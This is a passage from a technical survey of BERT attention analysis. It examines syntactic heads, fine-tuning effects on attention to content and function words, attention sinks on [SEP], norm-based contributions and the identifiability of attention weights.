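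The two best heads had average attention weights of 0.201 and 0.209. An even split over 12 tokens plus [CLS] and [SEP] would give each token 0.07, so these weights are well above even but far from dominant. Kovaleva and colleagues point out that both averages exceed the 99th percentile for all heads. If they computed that percentile from the 144 averages, this means little, because the top one or two heads would exceed it whatever they attended to. Leaving out neighbours does not remove other regularities. In their example, "He was becoming agitated", both heads give "he" a high weight in the row for "agitated". "He" refers to the person who feels the emotion, but it is also the first word, the only pronoun and the grammatical subject. The researchers call their evidence limited, and disabling either head did not lower accuracy on the GLUE tasks.

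Zhao and Bethard instead kept neighbouring words in the analysis and measured the effect of distance. Their regression predicted how much weight their negation head gave to the negation word from the distance to that word and whether the negation applied (scope). Scope explained far more of the variance than distance did (207.7 against 1.5), so adjacency is not a good explanation for this head, at least. The same heads also tended to do well on both Sherlock Holmes stories and product reviews, although different annotators had marked the two collections by different rules.

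### Grammatical heads after fine-tuning

Htut, Phang and colleagues repeated the test in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* (2019), using BERT-large and two copies fine-tuned on CoLA and MNLI. They too picked the word with the largest weight, excluded the special tokens and reported the best head for each relation, but they ignored the direction of the link.

| Relation | Pre-trained | After CoLA | After MNLI | Fixed distance |
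|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 60.7 | 59.7 | 59.5 | 40.4 |
| Object | 86.4 | 84.2 | 83.0 | 40.5 |
| Adjective modifying a noun | 84.0 | 86.4 | 81.7 | 78.7 |
| Adverbial clause | 26.6 | 28.0 | 34.5 | 10.2 |
| Clause as subject | 48.1 | 51.9 | 63.0 | 25.9 |

Fine-tuning barely changed most accuracies. The best score for objects fell by 2.2 points on CoLA, even though CoLA involves judging whether sentences are grammatical, so it is the GLUE task where one would most expect heads that track grammatical relations to improve. A strong verb–object link in a CoLA model's heatmap is therefore probably a product of pre-training. The link may still be useful for CoLA, since a head that is right 86% of the time may already be good enough.

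The exceptions are the two clause relations on MNLI, from which Htut and colleagues infer that fine-tuning on a task about meaning encourages long-distance links. The gain of 14.9 points for clauses as subjects (such as "what he said" in "what he said surprised me") is the largest in the table, but it probably rests on very few cases. All scores for this relation are multiples of 1/27, so the test set may contain only 27 such clauses, and the gain would then be four more correct answers. Zhao and Bethard also object that Htut and colleagues had no control task to show how much scores would change by chance, and that they tracked only the best score, which would hide improvements in other heads.

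Htut and colleagues also tried to build a whole parse tree from each head's attention map. Even though they supplied the correct root of each tree, the results were not much better than trees made by linking each word to the next. RoBERTa, a BERT variant with longer pre-training on more data, did worse than BERT when they read off single links and better when they built trees. A ranking of models by the grammar in their attention can therefore depend on the method used to extract that grammar.

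*Have Attention Heads in BERT Learned Constituency Grammar?* (Luo, 2021) looked at phrases rather than links between words. Luo compared the rows of neighbouring words in a head's attention map, split the sentence where the rows differed most, and repeated this within each part. The best head in pre-trained BERT-base scored an F1 of 39.47 out of 100, while a rule that always splits off the first word scored 39.46. Luo's procedure is also biased towards trees of that shape, so the attention weights may have contributed little to the overall score.

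The heads did better on particular kinds of phrase. The best head recovered 46.5% of noun phrases, compared with 24.9% for the rule. Fine-tuning on QNLI raised this to 51.0%, and fine-tuning on STS-B lowered it to 44.2%. In the upper layers, fine-tuning on MNLI or QNLI raised the heads' average F1, while fine-tuning on QQP or STS-B lowered it. Luo reports no repeated runs or control task, so changes of a few points may not be specific to the tasks.

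### Counting content words and function words

The most direct claim that GLUE tasks leave a linguistic mark on attention comes from Jang, Byun and Shin, in *A Study on How Attention Scores in the BERT Model are Aware*. They expected tasks about meaning to strengthen attention to content words, and tasks about grammar to strengthen attention to function words, such as "the", "of" and "and". They fine-tuned BERT-base on five GLUE tasks and on WiC, which asks whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. Their procedure for each input has five steps:

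1. Average the attention maps of the 12 heads in a layer.
2. Remove the special tokens.
3. Where BERT has split a word into several tokens, average their weights.
4. For each token, pick the token to which it gives the largest weight. If that is the token itself, take the runner-up.
5. Label each picked token as a content word or a function word with an automatic tagger, count the picks in each class, and divide by the total.

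They report these figures for the last layer:

| Task | Content words, before | Content words, after | Function words, before | Function words, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 1.27 | 1.12 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| MRPC | 1.32 | 1.26 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| MNLI | 1.37 | 1.17 | 0.17 | 0.61 |
| SST-2 | 1.13 | 1.15 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| QQP | 1.11 | 1.15 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| WiC | 1.33 | 1.38 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

After fine-tuning, BERT pays more attention to function words on CoLA, MRPC and MNLI, and to content words on SST-2, QQP and WiC. Jang and colleagues conclude that BERT learns during fine-tuning which word classes a task requires.

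The figures do not match the procedure. Dividing by the total should produce two shares that sum to 1, but the pairs sum to between 1.46 and 1.90, and every figure for content words is greater than 1. Jang and colleagues do not explain this. One possibility is that they also divided each share by how common the class is, so that 1 means a class gets exactly as many picks as its numbers would predict. If *p* is the proportion of content words in the text, the figures should then satisfy

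$$p\cdot\text{content}+(1-p)\cdot\text{function}=1$$

For CoLA, this gives *p* = 0.70 before fine-tuning and 0.69 after. Across the six tasks, *p* lies between 0.66 and 0.71, and fine-tuning hardly changes it, as expected if *p* describes the text rather than the model.

If this is right, the figures already account for content words being more numerous, and function words get fewer picks on every task than would be expected from their number, even after fine-tuning on CoLA. On this reading, function words' share of the picks falls slightly on SST-2, from about 21% to just under 20%, and roughly doubles on CoLA, from about 11% to 22%.

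### Did the task cause the shift?

These last-layer figures are a poor basis for explaining predictions because the classifier uses only the final [CLS] vector. Replacing all the attention weights in the last layer's rows for ordinary words with random numbers would leave every prediction unchanged. Yet these are the rows that remain once the special tokens are removed. Their weights don't affect the training loss, so any shift in them must be a side effect of changes that helped the [CLS] row or of changes in earlier layers.

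The shift could still be an indirect sign of what the model learned, but the choice of text seems to matter more than fine-tuning does. Before fine-tuning, the figure for function words is 0.17 on MNLI and 0.79 on QQP. The same pre-trained model produced both figures, so the gap of 0.62 must come from the inputs. The largest change from fine-tuning is 0.44, on MNLI.

The match between tasks and word classes is also weaker than it appears. MRPC and QQP both test whether two texts mean the same thing, but Jang and colleagues count a rise in function words on MRPC and a rise in content words on QQP as support for their hypothesis. They justify this by saying that MRPC paraphrases often differ in their function words. They describe MNLI as depending on both meaning and grammar, so they could have counted a rise in either word class as support.

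Their word classes are broad, too. Content words include pronouns, adverbs and all verbs except modals. In "that , in itself , is extraordinary .", "itself" and "is" count as content words, as does "extraordinary". "Not" counts as a content word because it is an adverb, while "no" before a noun is a function word, so a model that learned to attend to negation would raise both counts. The lists have no class for punctuation, even though Clark and colleagues found that heads in the last layers of pre-trained BERT attend strongly to full stops and commas. Many of the picks may therefore have been tokens in neither class.

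Counting only the token with the largest weight in each row can register a tiny change in attention and miss a large one. Suppose a row gives [SEP] 0.90, "in" 0.020, "extraordinary" 0.019, and every other token less. If [SEP] is excluded, the counted token is "in", a function word with 2% of the weight. If fine-tuning raises "extraordinary" to 0.021, the counted token becomes a content word. In another row, where "extraordinary" is already the counted token with a weight of 0.021, raising it to 0.50 does not change the count.

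Averaging the heads first adds another distortion. If seven heads give "in" an attention weight of 0.10 and "extraordinary" 0.05, while the other five give them 0.05 and 0.60, the averages are 0.08 and 0.28. The layer then counts as favouring a content word, although most of its heads favour a function word.

Word frequency is another confound because function words are among the most common words in English and most content words are rarer. Pande and colleagues list heads that attend to rare words among the types that earlier researchers have identified. Such a head would look like a content-word head even if it responded only to frequency. Separating word class from frequency would require comparing function words and content words of similar frequency, which is hard because few function words are rare.

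Jang and colleagues fine-tuned one model per task, although copies trained with different random seeds differ most in their last layers. When Zhao and Bethard trained ten copies on their negation task, the F1 of the same head had a standard deviation of 7.9 points across the copies. Repeated runs and a control task with arbitrary labels could show whether the rise on CoLA depends on grammar. The smaller changes on SST-2 and QQP are particularly hard to interpret without these checks.

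Jang and colleagues also report that layers 1, 10, 11 and 12 tend to favour content words, while layers 2, 4, 8 and 9 tend to favour function words, regardless of the fine-tuning task. They present this as a general linguistic property of BERT's layers. Since the preference is the same after six different tasks, it probably comes from pre-training.

### Split words and excluded tokens

BERT splits uncommon words into several tokens. In the text that Clark and colleagues used, it split about 8% of the words. To get one attention weight for a split word, they added up the weights of its tokens, whereas Jang and colleagues averaged them. A word made of three tokens with a weight of 0.1 each gets 0.3 by the first method and 0.1 by the second, so it would rank above a word with a weight of 0.2 in the first study and below it in the second. Split words are mostly content words, so adding tends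 to give a higher count of content words among the most-attended words than averaging does.

All of these word-level tests except Zhao and Bethard's leave out [CLS] and [SEP] or use only the weights between words. Rogers and colleagues object that if attention to special tokens matters for the model's predictions, attention between words is not enough to support conclusions. They add that the [CLS] vector may hold part of the sentence's structure, which would be missing from any tree built from links between words.

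Clark and colleagues found that leaving out the special tokens did not change the accuracy of most heads much. This is a good defence of their own test, which measures where a head puts its weight when a particular relation is present. It doesn't apply to a count like that of Jang and colleagues, which includes a pick from every token, even those that give nearly all their weight to [SEP].

### Do grammatical heads influence predictions?

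Even a head that passes all these tests may contribute little to the model's predictions. Luo masked the heads in each layer that were best or worst at recovering phrases. On QQP, masking the seven best heads per layer lowered BERT-base's accuracy by over ten points more than masking the seven worst. For RoBERTa, masking up to six of the worst heads hurt performance more than masking the same number of the best. The BERT result shows that heads better at recovering phrases matter more, but they may matter for a reason other than phrase structure.

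Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, redirected attention instead of removing heads. They used GPT-2 small, in which earlier researchers had found four heads that attend from verbs to their subjects. One of their 48 sentences begins "The flower by the bed is", and the next word can be "blooming", which suits the flower, or "made", which suits the bed. They forced the four heads to attend only to "bed" when processing the verb. They scored the model's preference between the two words on a scale where 1 means the model behaves as if the sentence were "The flower is" and 0 as if it were "The bed is".

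The average dropped from 0.94 to 0.72, but it should have dropped below 0.5 if the four heads determined what the model treats as the subject. To check whether these heads were special, Timkey and Linzen measured how much the preference changed between forcing heads to attend to the true subject and forcing them to attend to the other noun. Random sets of four other heads had a larger effect than the subject heads in 12.3% of simulations, too many to rule out chance by their 5% threshold. When they measured the effect on all possible next words, the figure was 3.5%, which suggests a special role. They think information about the subject may also reach the prediction by other routes, or that the heads mattered more earlier in training.

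GPT-2 processes text only from left to right, and Timkey and Linzen tested one sentence structure without fine-tuning, so BERT's object head might have more influence on a GLUE task. Confirming this would require a similar experiment on the fine-tuned model.

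## Why large weights on special tokens can carry little information

The word-level tests mostly leave out [CLS] and [SEP], although these tokens often receive more weight than all the words together. Clark and colleagues measured attention in pre-trained BERT-base on 1,000 Wikipedia passages and found that over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to [SEP]. Most passages were 128 tokens long and contained two [SEP] tokens, so an even split across all tokens would have given the pair only about 1/64 of the weight.

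Earlier layers tend to favour [CLS], as in the fine-tuned models of Kovaleva and colleagues. Clark and colleagues suggest that BERT may treat the special tokens, full stops and commas differently because they appear so reliably. Every input contains [CLS] and [SEP], pre-training never masks them, and full stops and commas are the most common tokens in the data apart from "the". A second version of BERT, trained on lower-cased text, showed a similar pattern, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

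### The no-op hypothesis

More than 90% of the weight in the rows for [SEP] goes to the [SEP] tokens themselves. This is evidence against one possible explanation for the large weights on [SEP], which is that it collects a summary of its paragraph for other tokens to read. If it did, its rows should spread their weight broadly over the paragraph.

Clark and colleagues therefore suspect that attention to [SEP] is a "no-op", a programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing. On this view, [SEP] is a harmless place to put attention weight, which must go somewhere even when a head has nothing useful to collect. The weights in the [SEP] rows don't fully rule out the summary explanation, since [SEP] could have gathered some information in the first few layers, where it receives less attention.

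Their other evidence comes from gradients. For each attention weight, they computed how much the loss in masked-word prediction would change if that weight changed slightly. Attention to [SEP] becomes high in layer 5, and from that layer on, the gradients for [SEP] are very small. They conclude that attending more or less to [SEP] does not substantially change BERT's output.

The chain rule shows what such a gradient consists of. If *L* is the loss, then

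$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_{ij}}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial o_i}\cdot v_j$$

The gradient of the loss with respect to the attention weight from token *i* to token *j* can be small because the head's output for token *i* hardly affects the loss, because token *j*'s value vector is short, or because that vector points in a direction that doesn't affect the loss. For attention to [SEP] to be a no-op, [SEP]'s value vector must be short, or at least leave the head's output close to zero. We can't determine whether it does from the gradients alone.

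### Splitting a head's output into weights and vectors

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured the vectors directly. Their measure includes the learned matrix that combines the outputs of the 12 heads. The part of this matrix that applies to one head has 64 rows and 768 columns. If *W*<sup>O</sup> is that part, the head adds the following vector to the update of token *i*:

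$$y_i=\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{n}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j\Big)W^O=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\alpha_{ij}\,(v_jW^O)=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j)$$

$$f(x)=(xW^V+b^V)\,W^O$$

Here *x*<sub>j</sub> is the vector of token *j* as it enters the layer, and *W*<sup>V</sup> and *b*<sup>V</sup> are the learned matrix and constant vector that turn it into a value vector. The rearrangement works because multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term by the matrix and then adding the results.

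Token *j* contributes α<sub>ij</sub>*f*(*x*<sub>j</sub>) to the output for token *i*, where α<sub>ij</sub> is the attention weight and *f*(*x*<sub>j</sub>) is token *j*'s transformed value vector. Norm-based analysis measures the length, or norm, of this contribution. Since *f*(*x*<sub>j</sub>) is the same in every row of the map, a norm-based map is an ordinary heatmap with each column multiplied by the length of its token's vector.

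An invented example with three tokens shows how this can reverse a ranking:

| Token | Attention weight | Length of *f*(*x*) | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| [SEP] | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| "is" | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| "extraordinary" | 0.1 | 4.0 | 0.40 |

The heatmap would show [SEP] as the darkest cell and "extraordinary" as the lightest, but "extraordinary" contributes almost three times as much as [SEP].

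The lengths in this example vary much more than is usual in BERT. Kobayashi and colleagues found that a vector's length is typically between 0.78 and 1.22 times the average for its head. Within that range, differences in length can reverse the order of two tokens only if their weights differ by a factor of less than about 1.6. A reader who compares two ordinary words with weights of 0.3 and 0.05 will usually get the order right. But lengths vary far more in some heads. In the most variable, the fourth head of layer 2, they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

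Most of this variation comes from the learned matrices. The vectors entering a layer have similar lengths, typically within 12% of the average, because layer normalisation has just rescaled them. The transformation *f* stretches some directions at least 1.8 times as much as others in the heads examined.

### Vector lengths in pre-trained BERT

Kobayashi and colleagues applied their method to 992 of the Wikipedia passages from Clark and colleagues' data. The attention weights were concentrated, as usual, on [CLS], [SEP] and punctuation. But when the researchers multiplied the weights by the vector lengths, these tokens' contributions were generally small.

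They then computed Spearman's rank correlation between attention weight and vector length. This correlation is 1 if the two always rise together, −1 if one always falls as the other rises, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Token type | Correlation between weight and length |
|---|---|
| [SEP] | −0.69 |
| [CLS] | −0.34 |
| Full stops and commas | −0.25 |
| All other tokens | −0.06 |

For [SEP], large weights tend to go with short vectors, as the no-op hypothesis predicts. This correlation was calculated across all heads and layers together, so it largely reflects differences between heads. Heads that put more weight on [SEP] tend to have shorter vectors for it, but some heads may still draw information from it.

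An appendix to the paper describes these correlations as between the weight and the length of the whole contribution, α*f*(*x*), which is probably a mistake. The length of the contribution grows in proportion to the weight, and vector lengths vary little, so the correlation for ordinary tokens would be strongly positive rather than −0.06.

Kobayashi and colleagues also tested the method on a Transformer that translates German into English. For each English word, they picked the German word with the largest attention weight or the largest contribution, and compared the pairs with those marked by people. In the best layer, the error rate was 25.0% for contributions and 29.8% for weights, averaged over five training runs. Many of the largest weights fell on the end-of-sentence token, whose vectors were short. This is good evidence that raw weights can obscure a linguistic pattern that contributions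 reveal, but it does not test whether contributions explain the model's choice of words.

Vector length also depends on how common a word is. The researchers ranked words from most to least frequent in BERT's training data and averaged each token's weight and vector length over all heads. Frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with length but only 0.06 with weight, so rarer words tend to have longer vectors without receiving much more attention. Without special tokens, full stops and commas, the correlations were 0.69 with length and 0.28 with weight, so these tokens do not account for the whole effect.

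Because function words are frequent, a given attention weight usually contributes less when it falls on "of" than when it falls on "extraordinary". The rise in attention to function words after fine-tuning on CoLA may therefore correspond to a smaller rise in what those words contribute. Kobayashi and colleagues think BERT discounts frequent words because they help little with the pre-training tasks. This is plausible, but word class could also explain part of the correlation with frequency.

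### Does the same thing happen after fine-tuning?

All of these measurements come from pre-trained BERT, and fine-tuning on GLUE could lengthen vectors that are short in the pre-trained model. Kobayashi and colleagues left fine-tuned BERT to future work, and other researchers have since counted norm-based patterns in fine-tuned models.

Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) give more direct evidence in *Quantizable Transformers*. They wanted to store each of BERT's numbers in 8 bits, which is difficult because a few are extremely large. They fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI and found that over 97% of these outliers in the feed-forward outputs of layers 10 and 11 were at the positions of [SEP], full stops and commas.

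They then examined one head's attention weights together with its value vectors. On some inputs, the head put almost all its weight on [SEP] and punctuation, whose value vectors were small, so its output was close to zero. On others, it moved some of the weight to ordinary words and so updated the representations of only some tokens.

The researchers chose this head because outliers appeared most often at position 180 of each 768-number vector, which they assigned to the third head's block of 64. That is a weak reason, since every BERT head reads all 768 numbers. Their evidence on value vectors in the MNLI model is also limited to a few example maps, which show that the no-op pattern can survive fine-tuning on a GLUE task, but not how many heads or inputs it applies to.

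### What vector lengths leave out

A contribution's length doesn't show its direction, and contributions in opposite directions cancel. In the three-token example, suppose that the contributions of [SEP] and "is" point in one direction and that of "extraordinary" points in exactly the opposite one. The head's output then has a length of 0.40 − (0.14 + 0.20) = 0.06, less than any of the three contributions. Contributions from different heads can also cancel, so for a whole layer, Kobayashi and colleagues add up a token's contributions from all the heads before measuring the length. This does not account for cancellation between tokens.

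A large weight on [SEP] can also shrink the head's output when [SEP]'s value vector is zero, because it leaves less weight for the other tokens. If a row gives [SEP] 0.9, the other tokens share 0.1. If the head could not attend to [SEP], the softmax would make each of their weights ten times as large, and the head's output would be ten times as long.

Lowering the attention weight on [SEP] raises the weights on other tokens. The gradients of Clark and colleagues don't capture this effect, because a gradient with respect to one attention weight treats the others as fixed. Small gradients therefore don't justify the broader conclusion that attending more or less to [SEP] makes little difference.

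Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, tested both kinds of change in vision Transformers, which use patches of an image as tokens and, like BERT, let every token attend to every other. They selected tokens that received a lot of attention but had short value vectors. Setting those value vectors to zero had little effect on the model's final vectors for the image patches, but blocking attention to the same tokens or giving them ordinary value vectors was disruptive. If BERT behaves similarly, a dark [SEP] column indicates that the head is adding little to the tokens in those rows.

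Finally, a large contribution to a head's output may have little effect on the predicted label. The residual connection adds that output to a vector that may have a much larger norm, and later layers can be insensitive to the change or reverse it.

In *Deneb-Vritra*, Khan, P and Shaik (2026) give an example from Laya, a model based on ModernBERT-large that answers multiple-choice questions about a text. Each option has a name and a description, and the model computes the option's score at a marker token in front of it. They attached the names to the wrong descriptions and measured how far the option with the correct name outscored the one with the correct description. They then replaced each attention head's output with its average, one head at a time, to see how much this lead shrank.

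Across the 448 heads, the attention weight from the markers to the names had a correlation of 0.01 with the effect of replacing a head on the score, so it did not help predict which heads mattered. This may be because replacing one head has little effect if several others do the same job. When Khan and colleagues blocked attention to the names in four neighbouring layers at a time, the correlation was 0.73, but it was calculated from only 13 overlapping groups of layers. They did not measure vector lengths, which might have predicted the effects of individual heads better than weights did.

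### Attention sinks

Researchers now use the term "attention sinks" for tokens that absorb attention whatever the input. Xiao and colleagues coined it while trying to make language models process long texts efficiently, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026). When their models kept only the most recent tokens in memory, predictions collapsed as soon as the first few tokens of the text dropped out. Keeping four of those initial tokens restored performance, even though they carried almost no meaning.

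*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews over 200 studies of sinks and treats BERT's attention to [SEP] and [CLS] as an early case. It defines a sink as a token that receives a disproportionate share of attention and carries little information. A column on a heatmap establishes only the first property. Fesser and colleagues avoid this problem by defining sinks by attention weight alone and testing separately what the sinks contribute.

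A widely discussed explanation is that heads need somewhere to put unused weight. Bondarenko and colleagues worked out how this could produce the outliers they found in BERT. The softmax never gives a token a weight of exactly zero, so a head can approach a no-op only by giving [SEP] a much higher score than every other token. If nine other tokens have equal scores, [SEP] needs a lead of 6.8 to receive a weight of 0.99, and a lead of 9.1 to receive 0.999. Layer normalisation shrinks large values before they reach the head, so the previous feed-forward network has to produce extremely large ones to create such a lead. Further training keeps increasing the lead, and the outliers grow with it.

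To test this account, they pre-trained BERT-base with each of two alternative forms of attention. "Clipped softmax" sets weights below a small threshold (about 0.03 in one successful version) to exactly zero. "Gated attention" multiplies each head's output for a token by a learned number between 0 and 1, so a head can turn its output down without a sink.

| Attention | Largest activation | Perplexity |
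|---|---|---|
| Standard | 735 | 4.49 |
| Clipped softmax | 21.5 | 4.39 |
| Gated | 39.2 | 4.45 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts masked words, so lower is better. The outliers became much smaller and prediction did not get worse, which strongly supports the idea that the outliers arise because standard attention makes it hard for a head to do nothing. The result is weaker evidence about the attention maps themselves, because Bondarenko and colleagues show only examples of these, and the new models can still produce no-op patterns. The researchers also did not test the new models on GLUE.

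Experiments on large text-generating models support part of this account. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that gating the attention output eliminated sinks in models with 1 billion and 15 billion parameters. Gating the value vectors removed the extreme activations but left the sinks, so sinks in these models do not require extreme activations.

How sinks form probably differs between architectures. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) reports that sinks and extreme activations occur together in modern language models largely because these models normalise vectors before each attention step. BERT normalises them afterwards. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) identifies several components that produce sinks in GPT-2, but also finds sinks in models that lack one or another of these components, and concludes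 that there is no universal mechanism. An explanation of how sinks form in GPT-2 may therefore be wrong for BERT, even if heads in both use sinks to avoid unwanted updates.

### Sinks that do carry information

Besides the no-op sink, Fesser and colleagues describe a second type, which they call broadcast, in which many tokens attend to the same token because it holds information they all need. Both types produce a vertical stripe on a heatmap, but in a broadcast the sink's value vector has a normal length, and the head adds nearly the same vector to every token that attends to it.

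The researchers first produced each type of sink in a small model. They trained a single head to output zero for some tokens and copy the others, and it learned to direct attention from the tokens it had to zero out to a token with a value vector close to zero. They trained another model to add information from one selected token to all the rest, and that token's value vector was about as long as an ordinary token's. They then found both types in DINOv2, a large vision Transformer. Sinks in its early and middle layers often had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, while those in deeper layers tended to look like broadcasts.

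They also prove how short a sink's vector must be if the head is to do almost nothing. Suppose that a sink receives at least 1 − ε of the weight in a row, that no value vector is longer than *V*, and that the head's output is no longer than δ. The length of the sink's value vector, *v*<sub>s</sub>, then satisfies

$$\|v_s\|\le\frac{\delta+\epsilon V}{1-\epsilon}$$

With a weight of 0.95, *V* = 1 and δ = 0.1, the sink's vector can be at most 0.16 long. With a weight of 0.5, the limit is 1.2, which rules out nothing, because the other tokens have enough weight to cancel a long vector. [SEP] receives half of all attention in BERT's middle layers, so its weight alone is not enough to tell the two types apart. The negative correlation between weight and length suggests that most heavy attention to [SEP] is of the no-op type, but a broadcast in a few heads could easily go unnoticed in the pooled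 figures.

Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025) propose instead, in *What are you sinking?*, that sinks serve as fixed reference points that help a model keep its representations of other tokens consistent. They report that in BERT and the multilingual encoder XLM-RoBERTa, the first token dominates in early layers and the last in deeper layers, which they attribute to how both models represent position. This pattern agrees with the shift from [CLS] to [SEP] that Clark and colleagues found. But it fits both the reference-point and no-op accounts, since both predict heavy attention to tokens that are present in every input. Both accounts may be right, with one explaining why heads need a sink and the other why it appears where it does.

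### Encoders newer than BERT

There is little evidence on other text encoders. Among these models, Su and colleagues discuss only BERT and RoBERTa. *JTCSE* (2025) reports that BERT-like models attend disproportionately to [SEP] or final punctuation in deeper layers, but it does not measure value vectors. Nobody appears to have published a dedicated study of attention sinks in ModernBERT or DeBERTa, two widely used successors to BERT.

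The results for BERT may not apply to ModernBERT, which normalises vectors before attention rather than after it. In two thirds of its layers, ModernBERT also limits each token's attention to the 64 tokens on either side. Most GLUE inputs fit in that window, but in a longer text many tokens cannot attend to a distant [SEP] in those layers, so any sink would have to be elsewhere. Khan and colleagues analysed attention in a fine-tuned ModernBERT-large, but they grouped tokens by their role in the question and did not measure sinks. A reader who finds a dark [SEP] column in a ModernBERT heatmap would need to measure the transformed value vectors before treating that attention as a no-op.

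## Different attention weights that give the same output

Attention weights can also mislead when no value vector is short. Suppose that a head's value vectors have only two numbers each, and that three tokens have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). The third vector lies halfway between the other two, so two very different sets of weights give the same result:

$$0.2\,(1,0)+0.2\,(0,1)+0.6\,(0.5,0.5)=(0.5,0.5)$$

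$$0.5\,(1,0)+0.5\,(0,1)+0\,(0.5,0.5)=(0.5,0.5)$$

Both sets of weights give the rest of the network the same vector, but on a heatmap the third token's cell would be the darkest with the first set and blank with the second.

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) call a head's attention weights identifiable for a given input if no other weights would give the same output. They proved that the weights are generally not identifiable when the number of tokens in the input exceeds the length of a value vector by more than one. Value vectors in BERT-base have 64 numbers, so the result applies to inputs of more than 65 tokens.

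### The proof

Adding 0.3 to each of the first two weights in the example and subtracting 0.6 from the third does not change the output, because the changes cancel: 0.3 (1, 0) + 0.3 (0, 1) − 0.6 (0.5, 0.5) = (0, 0). The null space is the set of all changes to the weights that cancel in this way. Here it consists of the multiples of (1, 1, −2).

The size of the null space depends on how many value vectors are independent, meaning that none of them can be made by scaling and adding the others. If *V* is the matrix with one value vector in each row, this number is its rank. Vectors of 64 numbers can include at most 64 independent ones, so for an input of *n* tokens

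$$\dim(\text{null space})=n-\operatorname{rank}(V)\ge n-64$$

An input of 92 tokens therefore has at least 28 independent ways of changing a row of weights without changing the output. The same limit applies to the transformed value vectors *f*(*x*) that Brunner and colleagues used instead, because multiplying the value vectors by another matrix cannot raise their rank.

The new weights must also be ones that a softmax could produce, so they must sum to 1 and none can be negative. The changes must therefore sum to zero, which removes at most one dimension and leaves at least *n* − 65. Because a softmax never returns exactly zero, any of the remaining changes keeps the weights from going negative if it is small enough. Valid alternatives are therefore guaranteed for inputs of 66 or more tokens.

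How far the weights can move depends on the input. In the example, the third token's weight could be anything from 0 to 1, as long as the other two tokens share the rest equally. In a row that gives [SEP] a weight of 0.99, the other weights total only 0.01 and can fall very little, so there may be no alternative that looks noticeably different.

### Effective attention

To remove this ambiguity, Brunner and colleagues split each row of weights into a part that lies in the null space and a part at right angles to it. They call the second part effective attention. If *a* is a row of weights and *N* is the null space, then

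$$a^{\perp}=a-\operatorname{proj}_{N}(a)$$

where proj<sub>N</sub>(*a*) is the point in the null space closest to *a*. For the weights (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), the dot product with (1, 1, −2) is −0.8. Dividing by 6, the squared length of (1, 1, −2), gives −0.133, so the null-space part is (−0.133, −0.133, 0.267). Subtracting it leaves (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). For (0.5, 0.5, 0), the null-space part is (0.167, 0.167, −0.333), and subtracting it also leaves (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Any two sets of weights that give the same output have the same effective attention.

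The values of effective attention can be negative and need not sum to 1, so they are not shares like ordinary attention weights. They also tend to look more evenly spread by construction, because effective attention has the smallest sum of squares of all the sets of weights that give a particular output. In the example, this sum is 0.33, compared with 0.44 and 0.50 for the two original sets. Effective attention can also give weight to a token that had none originally, as in the second set, where the third token goes from 0 to 1/3.

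Brunner and colleagues computed effective attention for pre-trained BERT-base on the Wikipedia passages that Clark and colleagues had used. The peak in attention to [SEP] in the middle layers disappeared, as did the peak on full stops and commas in layers 10 to 12. In one head of layer 4, [CLS] and [SEP] lost their weight, and the largest value away from the diagonal linked the verb "make" to the pronoun "them" 48 tokens away. The researchers warn against extrapolating from this single example.

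Norm-based analysis also gives [SEP] a smaller role than the raw weights do, and an example shows why it can agree with effective attention. Suppose two words have the value vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and [SEP] has the short vector (0.1, 0.1). If the raw weights are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, effective attention is about 0.18, 0.18 and 0.04. Because the [SEP] vector is short, adding about 0.08 to each word's weight replaces nearly everything that [SEP] contributes to the output.

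### The effect of input length

This correction depends on having enough tokens. If the second word is missing and the weights are 0.2 for the first word and 0.8 for [SEP], the two remaining value vectors, (1, 0) and (0.1, 0.1), are linearly independent. The null space then contains only zero, so effective attention is the same as ordinary attention. [SEP] still has a weight of 0.8, although its value vector is as short as before. Norm-based analysis would discount [SEP] with or without the second word.

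In BERT-base, effective and ordinary attention are identical for any input of up to 64 tokens whose value vectors are linearly independent. Brunner and colleagues confirmed this on the Wikipedia passages, where the correlation between the two was 1 for passages shorter than 64 tokens and fell as length increased.

Many GLUE inputs are too short for effective attention to help. Brunner and colleagues report that the 408 examples in the MRPC development set have 26 to 92 tokens, with a mean of 58 (though their total of 21,723 tokens gives a mean of 53). For the ten-token input "that , in itself , is extraordinary .", effective attention would almost certainly reproduce the ordinary heatmap, including any dark column for [SEP].

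Above 64 tokens, the effect grows gradually with input length. If a head puts all its weight on one token in an input of *n* tokens, and the value vectors have rank 64, the part that stays on that token is 64/*n*, averaged over all the tokens the head could have chosen. This average is 0.70 for the longest MRPC input and 0.50 for a passage of 128 tokens. A stripe can fade much more if the token's value vector is short or easy to build from the others.

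### Limits set by queries and keys

The proof shows that other weights would give the same output, but not that the head could have computed them. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, point out that a head computes its weights from the dot products of queries and keys. Since these vectors also have 64 numbers each, the table of scores fed into the softmax has a rank of at most 64. For an input of 128 tokens, an arbitrary table of weights could require scores of rank 127, which these queries and keys cannot produce.

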